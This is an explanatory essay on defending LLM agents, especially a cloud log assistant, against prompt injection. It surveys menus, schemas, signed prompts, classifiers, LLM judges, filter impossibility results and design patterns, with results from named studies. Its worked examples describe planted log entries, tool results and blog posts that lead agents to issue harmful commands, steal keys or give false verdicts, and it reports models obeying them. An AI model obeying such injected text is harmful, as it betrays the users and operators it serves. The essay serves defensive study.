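With a closed menu, the analyst picks a task such as "look for an intrusion", then an account and a date from lists. Ten tasks, 50 accounts and 90 dates give 45,000 possible prompts. Experts can inspect the ten templates, and a program can generate every combination in advance for testing. As in template replacement, none of the analyst's own wording reaches the model.

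A menu excludes every question that its designers did not foresee. This matters most during an unusual attack, when the analyst is likely to need to ask an unusual question. A menu also doesn't verify that the analyst is allowed to view a particular account, so the system needs a separate access check.

A schema lists the fields a request must contain and the form each may take. For the log assistant, the fields could be a 12-digit account number, a start and end time, and an event type from a fixed list. A grammar sets rules for whole expressions, so the analyst could combine conditions in a small query language, such as failed logins by one account from outside the country after midnight. Ordinary software parses the request and rejects it if it doesn't fit the schema or grammar.

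The guarantee depends on the least restricted field. A field that accepts only 12-digit numbers can't contain an instruction, but a username field that accepts up to 64 letters, digits and underscores can, because "mark_this_session_as_benign" is a valid username. As with CIAF's process names, the front end can accept only known names or replace each name with a number. It needs numbers if the intruder can create accounts, because a known name could then be an instruction. If the front end also passes on a free-text comment field, the guarantee no longer holds.

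Schemas suit information that already has a structure. In a medical system, a patient's age, temperature and medication codes fit a schema easily, but the patient's description of how the pain started does not. Dropping the description may lose the detail that matters most for the diagnosis, but keeping it lets free text through. A request can also match the schema but be wrong, for example because its time range covers the wrong night.

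### Signed prompts

A digital signature lets software check who issued a message and whether anyone has changed it since. The signer runs the message through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, then uses a private key to compute a signature from the fingerprint. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but nobody can forge it without the private key.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, apply signatures to the prompts that pass through an agent. An authenticated prompt has the structure

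P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

where σ is a signature covering the other parts. Agents often derive new prompts from old ones, as when "analyse last night's logs" leads to "open the login records". Each new prompt carries the text and signature of its immediate parent and of the user's original prompt. It also inherits a policy, which includes a set A of allowed resources and a set D of denied ones:

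A(child) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organisation)

D(child) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organisation)

A resource stays allowed only if all three policies allow it, so permissions can shrink along a chain of prompts but never grow.

Suppose the analyst's request allows the assistant to read logs and denies it access to credentials. An intruder's log entry then causes the LLM to request a password file. A program outside the model verifies the signature on the request, combines the policies and refuses, because the file is on the denied list. It would also refuse a file that no policy mentions, since it works as an allowlist.

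The policy provides more of the protection here than the signature. The agent signs derived prompts with its own key, so an agent acting on injected text will put a valid signature on the hijacked request. The signature proves which agent made the request and that nobody has altered the attached policy, but not that the analyst wanted the file. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of permissions that an agent legitimately holds. They call policy authoring the biggest limitation, because the system will enforce a policy as written even if it is incomplete.

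A hash chain protects the agent's stored history in a similar way. Each update produces a new hash from the previous hash, the signature on the request and the result, so a later insertion breaks the chain. A cloud provider could use such a chain to show that nobody had changed a log entry after the system recorded it. But if an intruder sent a hostile browser name, the log entry containing that name would be authentic and would pass the check.

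Rajagopalan and Rao add an optional LLM to catch requests that stay within the policy but stray from the user's purpose. It scores the difference between the original prompt and the current operation. They describe this layer as advisory and the LLM as "a measurement tool, not a security boundary", but elsewhere they list the guarantee against drift from the user's purpose as cryptographic. They report 100 per cent detection with no false positives across six categories of attack, without saying how many attacks or harmless requests they tried. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the implementation builds on the MACAW platform. The argument that permissions only shrink doesn't depend on this evaluation, but the detection rate needs independent confirmation.

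Requiring signatures excludes legitimate unsigned material, such as logs from an old server or a report from a partner company. The policy check also blocks any legitimate operation that the policy's author forgot to allow.

### Keyword rules, classifiers and LLM judges

The remaining checks accept free text and look for signs of an attack. A lexical rule can guarantee that an exact string is blocked, which is useful for removing invisible characters or the markers that separate instructions from data, but it may miss the same idea expressed in different words.

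*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested keyword and pattern rules that look for four signs of injection: phrases that override instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt, role-play triggers and encoded text. On ordinary test data, the rules raised no false alarms but caught only 3.5 per cent of the attacks. They also wrongly flagged 337 (23 per cent) of 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related topics.

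False refusals of this kind would be a serious problem for the log assistant, because its users routinely write about attacks. An analyst might reasonably ask, "Did any log entry tell the assistant to ignore its instructions?" A rule that blocks the phrase "ignore its instructions" would block her question.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each text an attack score, usually between 0 and 1. Shire and Kim's best classifier, a version of the small language model DeBERTa-v3, had an F1 score of 0.988 on data similar to its training data and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless prompts. But it blocked 31 per cent of 872 harmless security-related prompts from public collections.

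Changing the threshold did not solve this problem. Shire and Kim trained three types of classifier five times each and tried every threshold on a fine grid. No threshold kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above while blocking 10 per cent or less of the harmless prompts from public collections. The classifiers often gave harmless prompts high attack scores rather than borderline ones. In one training run, the DeBERTa classifier gave 32 per cent of the full harmless set scores of 0.9 or higher.

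More training data helped the classifier only on prompts that resembled the new data. The researchers wrote 419 harmless security-related prompts and added them to the training set. False alarms then fell from 48 to 0.1 per cent on test prompts written in the same style, but only from 31.4 to 31.0 per cent on the public collections. Testing only on the researchers' own prompts would have missed the remaining false alarms on public data.

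Format and subject matter also affected the results. The DeBERTa classifier blocked 81 per cent of harmless security-related prompts that had been wrapped in JSON (a common format for log entries), padded with other text or given an official-looking prefix. A smaller classifier based on DistilBERT caught nearly all attacks in medical language with almost no false alarms, but missed more than half of those in the language of computer code. A builder therefore needs test data from the system's own field.

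An LLM judge receives the text with instructions for judging it, so it can respond to meaning that a smaller classifier misses. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge based on GPT-5.5 with two sizes of the specialised classifier Llama Prompt Guard 2 and with Jev, a model trained to produce probabilities for automated decisions. The default threshold was a score of 0.5.

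| Detector | Attacks missed at default threshold | False alarms at default threshold | Attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 93.2% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Jev | 64.9% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 17.1% | 13.0% | 8.4% |

These figures come from an unusual mix of 47,611 examples. About 86 per cent of the attacks came from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in outside content. Nearly all the harmless examples came from PIDS-Bench, which includes many prompts designed to trigger false alarms. The table shows how badly a detector can do on unfamiliar data, but a company's own rates could be much better.

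Lan and colleagues also tried a two-stage arrangement in which a faster detector handled clear cases and sent uncertain ones to the LLM judge. To miss no more than 1 per cent of attacks, the system had to send more than 91 per cent of inputs to the judge, and it still raised false alarms on 41 to 46 per cent of harmless inputs. The false alarms were partly due to the researchers setting the judge to avoid missing attacks, a setting at which it flagged 98.6 per cent of harmless inputs in the calibration data. The classifiers' scores were also a poor guide to which cases were uncertain. The attacks that the larger Prompt Guard missed had an average attack score of only about 0.01.

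A judge also processes the hostile text in the same stream as its own instructions, so an injection could affect its verdict. Shire and Kim, like Lan and colleagues, used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules).

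### When attacks are rare

Test sets usually contain far more attacks than a working system would receive. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is hostile, and a filter detects 95 per cent of hostile requests with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9 per cent. The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use to compare detectors at different attack rates, is

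precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the share of requests that are hostile, TPR is the detection rate and FPR is the false-alarm rate. Detecting every attack would barely raise precision, to 9.1 per cent. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095 per cent, or one legitimate request in 1,050.

The same thing happens with measured detection rates. Shire and Kim calculated that their DeBERTa classifier's precision would fall from 89 per cent when one prompt in ten is an attack to 7 per cent when one in 1,000 is. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that review an agent's tool calls after a session ends. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would score a random hijacked session above a random harmless one about 88 per cent of the time. At an attack rate of 2 per cent, it still raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.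 Changing only the proportion of difficult harmless sessions moved its precision between 3.9 and 11.7 per cent.

Attacks could make up an even smaller share of the inputs checked if a log assistant's filter screened every log entry as well as every question. With 3,000 entries per question, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 30 false alarms per question. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore treats the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate as the one that matters when a system screens every tool output. It also points out that choosing the threshold on the harmless examples used for testing favours the detector, because a real system must fix its threshold in advance.

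### Limits on any efficient filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can catch everything, however good the classifier or judge. The paper covers harmful output in general, of which prompt injection is one possible cause.

The main theorem of Ball and colleagues assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. The filter's designers may query the model during training, but the deployed filter lacks full access to the model's internals. The filter must accept harmless prompts with high probability, and those prompts must be varied, or "high-entropy". Ball and colleagues consider the difference in speed realistic. A filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and someone would then have to ensure that the filter was safe.

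The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve. The one they use takes a number n = p × q, where p and q are primes that only the puzzle's creator knows, and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

that is, the remainder after squaring r again and again, t times, and dividing by n. With toy values of p = 11, q = 23, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver squares ten times and gets 71. The creator can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to its remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) = 220, which is 144. The shortcut saves little with such small numbers, but if t is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings in sequence while the creator still needs relatively few steps.

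An attacker encrypts a harmful request into random-looking bits, using a key derived from a puzzle's solution. A text generator normally uses random bits to choose among possible next words. The attacker supplies the encrypted bits instead, and the generator writes an ordinary-looking prompt whose word choices encode them. The model that Ball and colleagues construct recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

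More computing power does not help the filter if the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that the attacker can use. Ball and colleagues show that, under other standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter running in polynomial time (the usual definition of "efficient") can detect the hostile prompts in either case.

Their theorem about output filters applies even to filters that run for longer than the model. For any model, they construct another of similar speed whose outputs look the same as the original's to every efficient filter but are harmful by a standard that the filter cannot compute. The harm might appear only when someone acts on the output, as with a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. The theorem is less relevant to harms that are easy to recognise, such as a command to delete a log, and they accept that filtering is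 trivial in such cases.

Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist, not that any model now in use has these hidden abilities or that every filter fails in practice. They concede that their main construction may be contrived, but note that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial have later led to real attacks, including a theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Their proof rules out a universal guarantee from filters without access to the model's internals, but it doesn't give a failure rate for any particular filter.

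The proof requires varied prompts, so it does not apply to closed menus. A choice among 45,000 prompts carries fewer than 16 bits of information, far too few for an encrypted instruction. The proof also covers filters that edit prompts, but only if a hidden mark in the text survives the permitted edits. Template replacement removes any such mark because the front end discards the original text. The proof is more relevant to log entries, which are varied and partly written by strangers.

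Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a similar limit in existing models. Their filters query a model up to a fixed number of times for each prompt and select one of its outputs. With one kind of filter, raising the maximum from 1 to 16 queries reduced the rate of harmful outputs from 42 to 28 per cent for the smallest model reported and from 24 to 12 per cent for the largest. At 64 queries, the rates were 26 and 9 per cent. Dutt and colleagues conclude that the rate levels off at a "harm floor" above zero.

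The experiment supports a permanent floor less strongly than this suggests. The largest model's rate fell by another quarter between 16 and 64 queries, and the researchers didn't test more than 64. Their theoretical result gives a positive minimum for each fixed number of queries, but that minimum could approach zero as the number grows.

The remaining harm is more likely to come from filters that failed to recognise harmful outputs, or from prompts that the model answered harmfully nearly every time, than from a shortage of queries. If each output had an independent 24 per cent chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful only about once in eight billion times, so a filter that recognised harm would almost always find a safe output. The filters and the harm labels relied on simple keyword-based rules, so some of the measured harm may reflect labelling errors. These filters choose among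 outputs, so the results apply only indirectly to a front end that checks inputs.

### What an imperfect filter is good for

A filter can still be useful without a guarantee, because it makes attackers work harder and alerts the defender to some of their attempts. When Shire and Kim set their DeBERTa classifier to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, it caught 98.4 per cent of attacks similar to those in its training data. At the default threshold, it also caught nearly 99 per cent of attacks disguised with substituted or invisible characters, though it had trained on the same kinds of disguise. A filter like this should stop most attackers who copy known prompts from the internet.

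The effort required of a more determined attacker is harder to estimate. The GPT-5.5 judge missed 17.1 per cent of attacks. If every attempt had that chance of getting through, an attacker would need about six attempts on average, about five of which would raise alarms. An adaptive attacker would probably need fewer attempts on the real system, especially after practising in private on a downloadable classifier. Shire and Kim, Lan and colleagues, and Abbasi and colleagues all measure how many attacks a detector catches, not how much time or money attackers need.

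Alerts can be useful even if most are false. In the example with 100,000 requests, a flagged request is about 87 times as likely to be hostile as an average one. It therefore makes sense to review the flagged sessions first, although an alert is weak grounds for refusing an analyst in the middle of an incident. Reviewing a finished session can reveal an attack that would otherwise go unnoticed, even though it doesn't undo the damage.

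Builders can also raise the share of alarms that are real by running the filter only on high-value decisions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for deepfake detection, where attacks can make up a larger proportion of such cases. If 1 in 100 requests to export evidence were hostile, compared with 1 in 1,000 requests overall, about 49 per cent of the same filter's alarms on exports would be real.

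Menus, allowlists and schemas without free text can guarantee that only permitted input reaches the model, provided the code enforcing them is correct. Signatures can guarantee who issued a prompt and that no one has changed it. Keyword rules, classifiers and LLM judges can only lower the rate of successful attacks, so the system must stay within acceptable limits even when they miss an attack.

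## How can the front end and the back end be joined?

The harm from a missed attack depends largely on where the checks sit relative to the back end. The table shows five ways to join the front end and the back end, and the path data takes in each.

| Join | Data path |
|---|---|
| Gate in series | Question → check → LLM → answer |
| Template replacement | Question → matching → expert's prompt → LLM → answer |
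| Checks on both sides | Question → check → LLM → check → answer |
| Parallel check | Question → LLM and check at the same time → answer, if the check passes |
| Check at every tool call | Question → LLM → proposed call → check → tool → result → LLM, repeated until the LLM answers |

With a gate in series, the LLM receives nothing until the check has approved the question, so the system can fail closed if the check crashes. Once the question is approved, the back end runs unsupervised. Log entries arrive later by another route, so checking them requires a second gate there. Template replacement, which Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia use, has the same layout and limitation.

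*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, a design with checks on both sides. A long-lived agent keeps the user's personal data and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task it creates a temporary agent, which the system deletes afterwards. A "data minimiser" limits what the temporary agent knows, a firewall checks everything it exchanges with outside services, and a response filter checks the result before the long-lived agent receives it.

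Suppose a user asks for a trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns a note containing an instruction to pay $500. The firewall should reject the note because it doesn't fit the expected form of a flight result. If the note gets through anyway, it reaches only a short-lived agent with little information. The firewall's rules are fixed, but the minimiser's policy is a set of prompts that the system refines after each task, so part of the protection depends on how a model behaves. In a log assistant, the output check could catch a suspicious link or a malformed verdict, but not a false verdict in the correct form.

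A parallel check runs while the LLM is working, and the system withholds the answer until the check has finished. This saves time, but it is safe only if the LLM can't change anything before the check finishes. Otherwise, the LLM could delete data before the check raises a warning. A parallel check can also just record its verdicts. Shah ran four filters this way alongside his test agents to measure what each one detected without changing what the agents read. A company could do the same to count a new filter's false alarms before letting it block anyone.

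### Checks at every tool call

An agent that chooses its own commands gives an attacker more to target than a system that only answers questions. Shah planted commands in cloud logs, many disguised as routine repair steps, and used test software to intercept the commands the agents issued. When the prompt allowed the agents to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86 per cent of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still issued other dangerous commands in 19 per cent of trials. Shah also saw Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise a planted command as suspicious, remove the malicious web address and issue the rest. An agent can therefore notice an attack and still do damage, which is a good reason to check the command itself.

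Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, do this for OpenClaw, a framework for agents that run on the user's own computer. Their system works in three steps:

1. Before the agent opens any outside content, the LLM reads the user's request and drafts rules for the task. The rules list permitted and forbidden network addresses, file paths and commands.
2. The user reviews the draft and can edit it. The operator's baseline rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, override the task rules.
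3. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, ordinary code compares the command, file path and network address with the lists. It denies the call if any of them is forbidden, asks the user if any of them is on neither list, and otherwise allows the call. If the user doesn't answer in time, it blocks the call.

Because the LLM drafts the rules first, no web page or log entry can influence them.

In one example, a user asks an agent to write a summary of three blog posts and save it in a reports folder. The task rules allow the agent to fetch pages from the blog and write to that folder, but forbid it to run system commands. The third post contains an instruction to send the user's private login key to an outside address and then delete the folder that holds the key. The LLM proposes the command, and the code denies it because the task rules forbid system commands and the baseline separately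 forbids access to the key. The agent then saves its summary as planned. However, these rules would not stop the same post from changing what the summary says.

Zhao and colleagues tested five models and refused every request for approval, to simulate the strictest setting. ClawGuard helped most against attacks hidden in the agent's own tools. Three benchmarks place hostile instructions in tool descriptions, tool responses or skill files (packages of reusable instructions for agents). On these, ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks prevented from 57 to 87 per cent, from 62 to 89.5 per cent and from 76 to 94 per cent.

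Attacks in web pages and local files more closely resemble text in a log. Even without ClawGuard, the models prevented at least 93 per cent of these attacks on every benchmark. Zhao and colleagues write that ClawGuard raised this rate to 100 per cent for all models, but their table lists 99.08 and 99.82 per cent for two of the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark.

On ordinary tasks, the agents kept 87.4 per cent of their original success rate when the researchers refused every approval, and 95.1 per cent when they allowed up to three approvals per task. Token use rose by about 5 per cent.

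ClawGuard does not cover attacks that the user types. It also relies on the agent's own LLM to draft the rules, and weaker models seem to draft less precise ones. A more serious limit for a log assistant is that some attacks need no forbidden call. For example, one skill file in the tests contained an instruction to give high search-engine scores to websites about green energy, which corrupts the score. Zhao and colleagues say that six attacks of this kind succeeded against every model, but their results show only five successes against GPT-5.4 and none against Claude Sonnet 4.6. A planted log entry that led the assistant to report "no intrusion" would get past ClawGuard in the same way.

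### The contract at the join

Whichever join the builder chooses, the two parts need a contract that states which fields may cross between them, what type each field has and who may set it. For the log assistant, the contract might look like this:

| Field | Permitted values | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One of ten template numbers | The analyst, from a menu |
| Account | A 12-digit number that the analyst has permission to view | The analyst; access control confirms it |
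| Time range | Two timestamps, at most 24 hours apart | The analyst |
| Instructions | The text of an approved template | The expert |
| Permissions | Read-only, for this account and time range | Ordinary code |
| Log records | Records from the selected account and period | The cloud provider and, in part, strangers |
| Verdict | "Intrusion", "no sign of intrusion" or "unclear", with record numbers | The LLM |

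The last column is easy to neglect. If the LLM can change the two timestamps after reading some of the logs, a planted log entry could make it search a night when nothing happened, even though the timestamps themselves can't contain an instruction. Likewise, the permissions must come from code that has not processed any log text.

Software can enforce the contract on the LLM's output as well as its input. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend restricting the model's output to a well-specified format, which several open-source libraries and commercial services can enforce. Where these tools can't enforce the format, code can check the output and ask the model to try again. A free-text "reason" field beside the verdict could still carry an instruction to the next model.

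The contract also has to stop the two parts from interpreting the same input differently. Suppose a JSON request includes the account field twice, with different numbers. Some programs use the first value and others the last. If the front end checks the analyst's access to the first account and the back end fetches the logs of the second, she sees logs without anything having checked her access to them. To prevent this, the front end can parse the request once and pass on only the resulting values, so the back end never handles the original text.

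Free text has no equivalent remedy, because a filter and an LLM may always interpret a passage differently. In Shah's test, several of the LLMs followed instructions inside log entries that the filters had missed. A two-part question can cause a similar problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if a classifier gives a single yes or no on relevance, an attacker can combine a relevant question with an unrelated one. The classifier may approve the whole text because one half is relevant, and the LLM then responds to both.

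### What a second layer adds

Suppose a system has a filter in front of the LLM and a check on its tool calls. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both:

P(breach) = P(passes first) × P(passes second | passed first)

The last term is the chance that the second layer misses an attack that the first layer missed. If each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks and their misses are independent, this chance is still 10 per cent, and 1 per cent of attacks get through. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, the chance is 100 per cent, and 10 per cent get through because the second layer stops no additional attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise allows designers to multiply the layers' miss rates only if the layers fail independently.

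False refusals accumulate because either layer can block a legitimate request. If one layer wrongly refuses 2 per cent of legitimate requests and the other independently refuses 3 per cent, together they refuse 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9 per cent. Depending on how much their false refusals overlap, the total could be from 3 to 5 per cent. A second layer can therefore increase false refusals even if it barely improves security.

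*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often layers fail together, using 560 agent actions that a gate should block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the others were LLM judges.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, predicted if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
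| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each of these two judges missed 59 actions, and 29 of those were the same. In other words, when one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would perform equally well:

n = ln P(both miss) / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge was worth about a third of an independent layer. Pairing judges from different companies gave little or no improvement.

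Two LLMs may fail together because their developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Both may accept the same false claim of authority, or lack the same knowledge about a cloud service. Some dangerous actions are also harder for any detector to recognise. Yang attributes 32 to 62 per cent of the excess joint misses to this difficulty, depending on the estimation method, and could not identify what caused the rest. An attacker could increase the overlap by writing text that misleads both models.

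The rules fail for other reasons, mainly unfamiliar wording, which makes them a better complement to an LLM judge. But their developers had tuned or patched them using two of the three collections in the test set. On the third, which covered areas such as cloud identity and databases, the rules missed 53 per cent of dangerous actions. Yang found no sign that the rules and the judges failed together, but had too little data to establish that their failures were independent. The study also did not test an adaptive attacker, who could look for an action that matches no rule and describe it in a way that misleads the judge.

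### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Extra layers make a breach less likely, and a builder can also arrange the parts so that a misled LLM can do little harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an LLM has taken in untrusted input, the system must make it "impossible" for that input to trigger consequential actions. The LLM's output must not cause harm later either, for example through a link that leaks data or a sentence that misleads another model.

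"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six patterns that apply this principle. The two more complex ones, dual-LLM and code-then-execute, have one model direct the processing of data that it never reads.

In the action-selector pattern, the LLM translates the user's request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results. The log assistant's LLM could match "Did anyone break in last night?" to a stored query for failed logins, and ordinary code would display the matching records. Any text an intruder had left in the logs would never reach the LLM, but the analyst would have to interpret the records herself.

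Plan-then-execute lets the LLM see results, but only after it has committed to a list of actions. If a user asks an email assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the assistant plans to read the calendar and then email that one address. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a third action, though it can change the content of the email. Ordinary actions can also be dangerous in combination. If the plan is to find and move files, planted text could still make the agent send confidential files to a public drive. Plan-then-execute is also less flexible, since a log assistant with a fixed plan couldn't investigate an unexpected finding. ClawGuard is more permissive because it fixes which actions the agent may take but not their order.

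In the map-reduce pattern, named after a method of distributed computing, a separate LLM call reads each file and returns a tightly restricted answer (the "map" step), and a final step combines the answers (the "reduce" step). If the task is to collect invoices, for instance, each call could return only yes or no, and another LLM could then email the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file could be mistaken for an invoice, but it couldn't affect how the system treats any other file. The final step can use ordinary code, or an LLM if the restricted answers leave no room for an instruction.

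Context minimisation removes text from the LLM's context once it is no longer needed. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a price and add an instruction to offer a large discount. The LLM turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the request before the LLM writes a reply. The instruction can then influence the reply only if the query contains some of it.

### A medical chatbot in three designs

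Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply context minimisation to a chatbot that mediates between patients and doctors. An LLM summarises what the patient describes and searches a medical database. If it finds no suitable answer, it asks a doctor. It then explains the answer to the patient in plain language. They assume that the database and the doctor are trustworthy but that the patient may not be. The danger is that a patient could make the chatbot give false information or behave inappropriately in the doctor's name.

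| Design | What the LLM has when it writes the reply | Usefulness lost | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context minimisation | The symptom summary and the answer | Everything the summary leaves out | Survive in the summary and change the reply |
| Strong context minimisation | The answer only | The reply can't respond to what the patient said | Change the summary that the doctor or database receives |
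| Structured summary | The answer and a summary without free text | Symptoms that don't fit the form | Cause a wrong value in the summary |

Suppose a patient describes two days of chest pain and mentions that her father died of a heart attack. Her message also instructs the LLM to say that the doctor has prescribed a strong painkiller. In the first design, the software deletes her message after the LLM has summarised it. A summary that mentions only the chest pain leaves out the instruction, but also the family history. If the LLM copies the instruction into the summary, it can still affect the reply. A doctor who reads the summary would probably notice the instruction, unless the patient had hidden it in invisible characters. If the database supplies the answer, no doctor sees the summary.

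The second design deletes the summary as well, so the LLM explains the doctor's answer without any text that came from the patient. Her instruction can't add a false prescription at this stage, but the chatbot also can't relate the advice to her two days of pain or her worry about her father. She could still distort the summary before it reaches the doctor, and the doctor would then give a sound answer about the wrong symptoms.

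The third design replaces the written summary with a form, perhaps with fields for the location of the pain, its duration in days, its severity from 1 to 10 and a family history of heart disease. None of these fields can hold the instruction about the painkiller. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this design to keep most of the chatbot's usefulness if a rigid format can describe the symptoms, but they argue for this view without testing it with patients. The family history reaches the doctor only because the form's designer included a field for it. An LLM can also enter a wrong value, even without an attack, so it would be sensible to show the patient the completed form before the doctor receives it.

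### Rebuilding the log pipeline

In the log assistant, the untrusted text is in the data, so deleting the analyst's question would not help. Map-reduce fits better, and it requires the builder to know which parts of a record a stranger can write.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) divides log fields into those that the cloud provider generates, such as the identity behind a request, and those that the client supplies, such as file and browser names. It recommends that software shorten client-supplied text, escape its special characters and mark it as data before an LLM reads it. It also recommends linking related records only through provider-generated fields. The paper's prototype follows the second recommendation but not the first. The paper lists CIAF, the subject of other papers that Alharthi co-wrote, among the systems that do not treat log data as untrusted.

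Attacks can cause harmful actions as well as wrong verdicts. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how attackers used crafted requests to plant misleading data in a system's monitoring records, which led maintenance agents to compromise their own servers. Sanitising the records according to their structure blocked these attacks without reducing normal performance.

A redesigned log assistant could go further and keep client-supplied text away from every step except one:

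1. The analyst selects a task, an account and a time range. Ordinary code fetches the records with a read-only credential.
2. The code separates provider-generated fields from client-supplied ones. It sorts events such as logins, deletions and changed settings by their type, without an LLM.
3. For each record that contains client-supplied text, a separate LLM call reads that record alone. The model has no tools and returns one value from each of two lists: the type of attack (such as SQL injection, password guessing, none or unclear) and the strength of the evidence (none, weak or strong).
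4. The code rejects any other output and marks the record as unreadable, which counts as suspicious.
5. The code groups the records by provider-generated fields, counts the values and applies fixed thresholds. Some events, such as switching off logging, raise an alarm whatever the LLM returns.
6. The code fills in a report template with the counts and the record numbers, so that the analyst can open the originals.

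The report for a night with 3,000 records might list 12 from one address with strong evidence of password guessing, then a successful login from the same address and a change to the logging settings. None of these values can contain an instruction, so a second LLM could safely turn them into readable paragraphs.

The redesign makes it harder to understand sequences of events. Manivannan and Alharthi argue that no single event supports a forensic conclusion, and that temporary credentials can scatter one intruder's actions across several apparent identities. The code in step 5 can connect records only in ways somebody has programmed. One compromise is to give each LLM call a whole session. The model can then detect that a password reset came just before a large download, but a single planted sentence could affect its assessment of every record in that session.

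An intruder who writes to the logs can still change the values for the record they write to, but can no longer change the values for other records, add a sentence to the report or trigger a tool call. Step 3 closely resembles the fixed-answer condition in Pandey and Bhujang's study, in which false claims of authority succeeded 33 per cent of the time and fake formatting 16 per cent. If an intruder left five such records and each had an independent 33 per cent chance of being hidden, all five would be hidden only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because the same model reads all five records and the intruder can reuse whichever wording works.

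The alarms in step 5 that use only provider-generated fields don't depend on these values, but an intruder can try to avoid triggering them. If three suspicious records from one address trigger an alarm, the intruder can generate only two from each of many addresses. An intruder can also send thousands of harmless requests that look like attacks, which could hide the real attack or lead the company to raise its alarm thresholds. If the intruder uses a stolen password, the provider-generated fields will correctly show which account acted, but the report will point to an innocent employee. If the analyst pastes an original record into a general-purpose chatbot for an explanation, the intruder's text reaches an LLM without any of these restrictions.

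## What does keeping untrusted data away from the planner guarantee?

In the redesigned log assistant, strangers' text reaches only one of the six steps. This is possible because the designer chose all six in advance. Other assistants have to plan their own steps from the user's request, and an LLM that plans usually reads the result of each step before choosing the next. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a way for an LLM to plan without reading any untrusted text.

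### Two models and a controller

The pattern divides the work between two LLMs. A privileged LLM receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined LLM reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and moves data between the two models. It stores every untrusted result under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged LLM only that name.

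Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged LLM tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The privileged LLM then requests a summary of VAR1, so the controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined LLM and stores the answer as VAR2. The privileged LLM tells the controller to display VAR2. If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined LLM reads that instruction, and it cannot delete anything.

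Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined LLM has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is one of them and then pass it to the privileged LLM.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It is hard to build, and one feature that mistakenly passes untrusted text to the privileged LLM undoes the protection. The user still reads the summary, which could contain a plausible request to paste some scrambled text into a website, and that text could be her private data.

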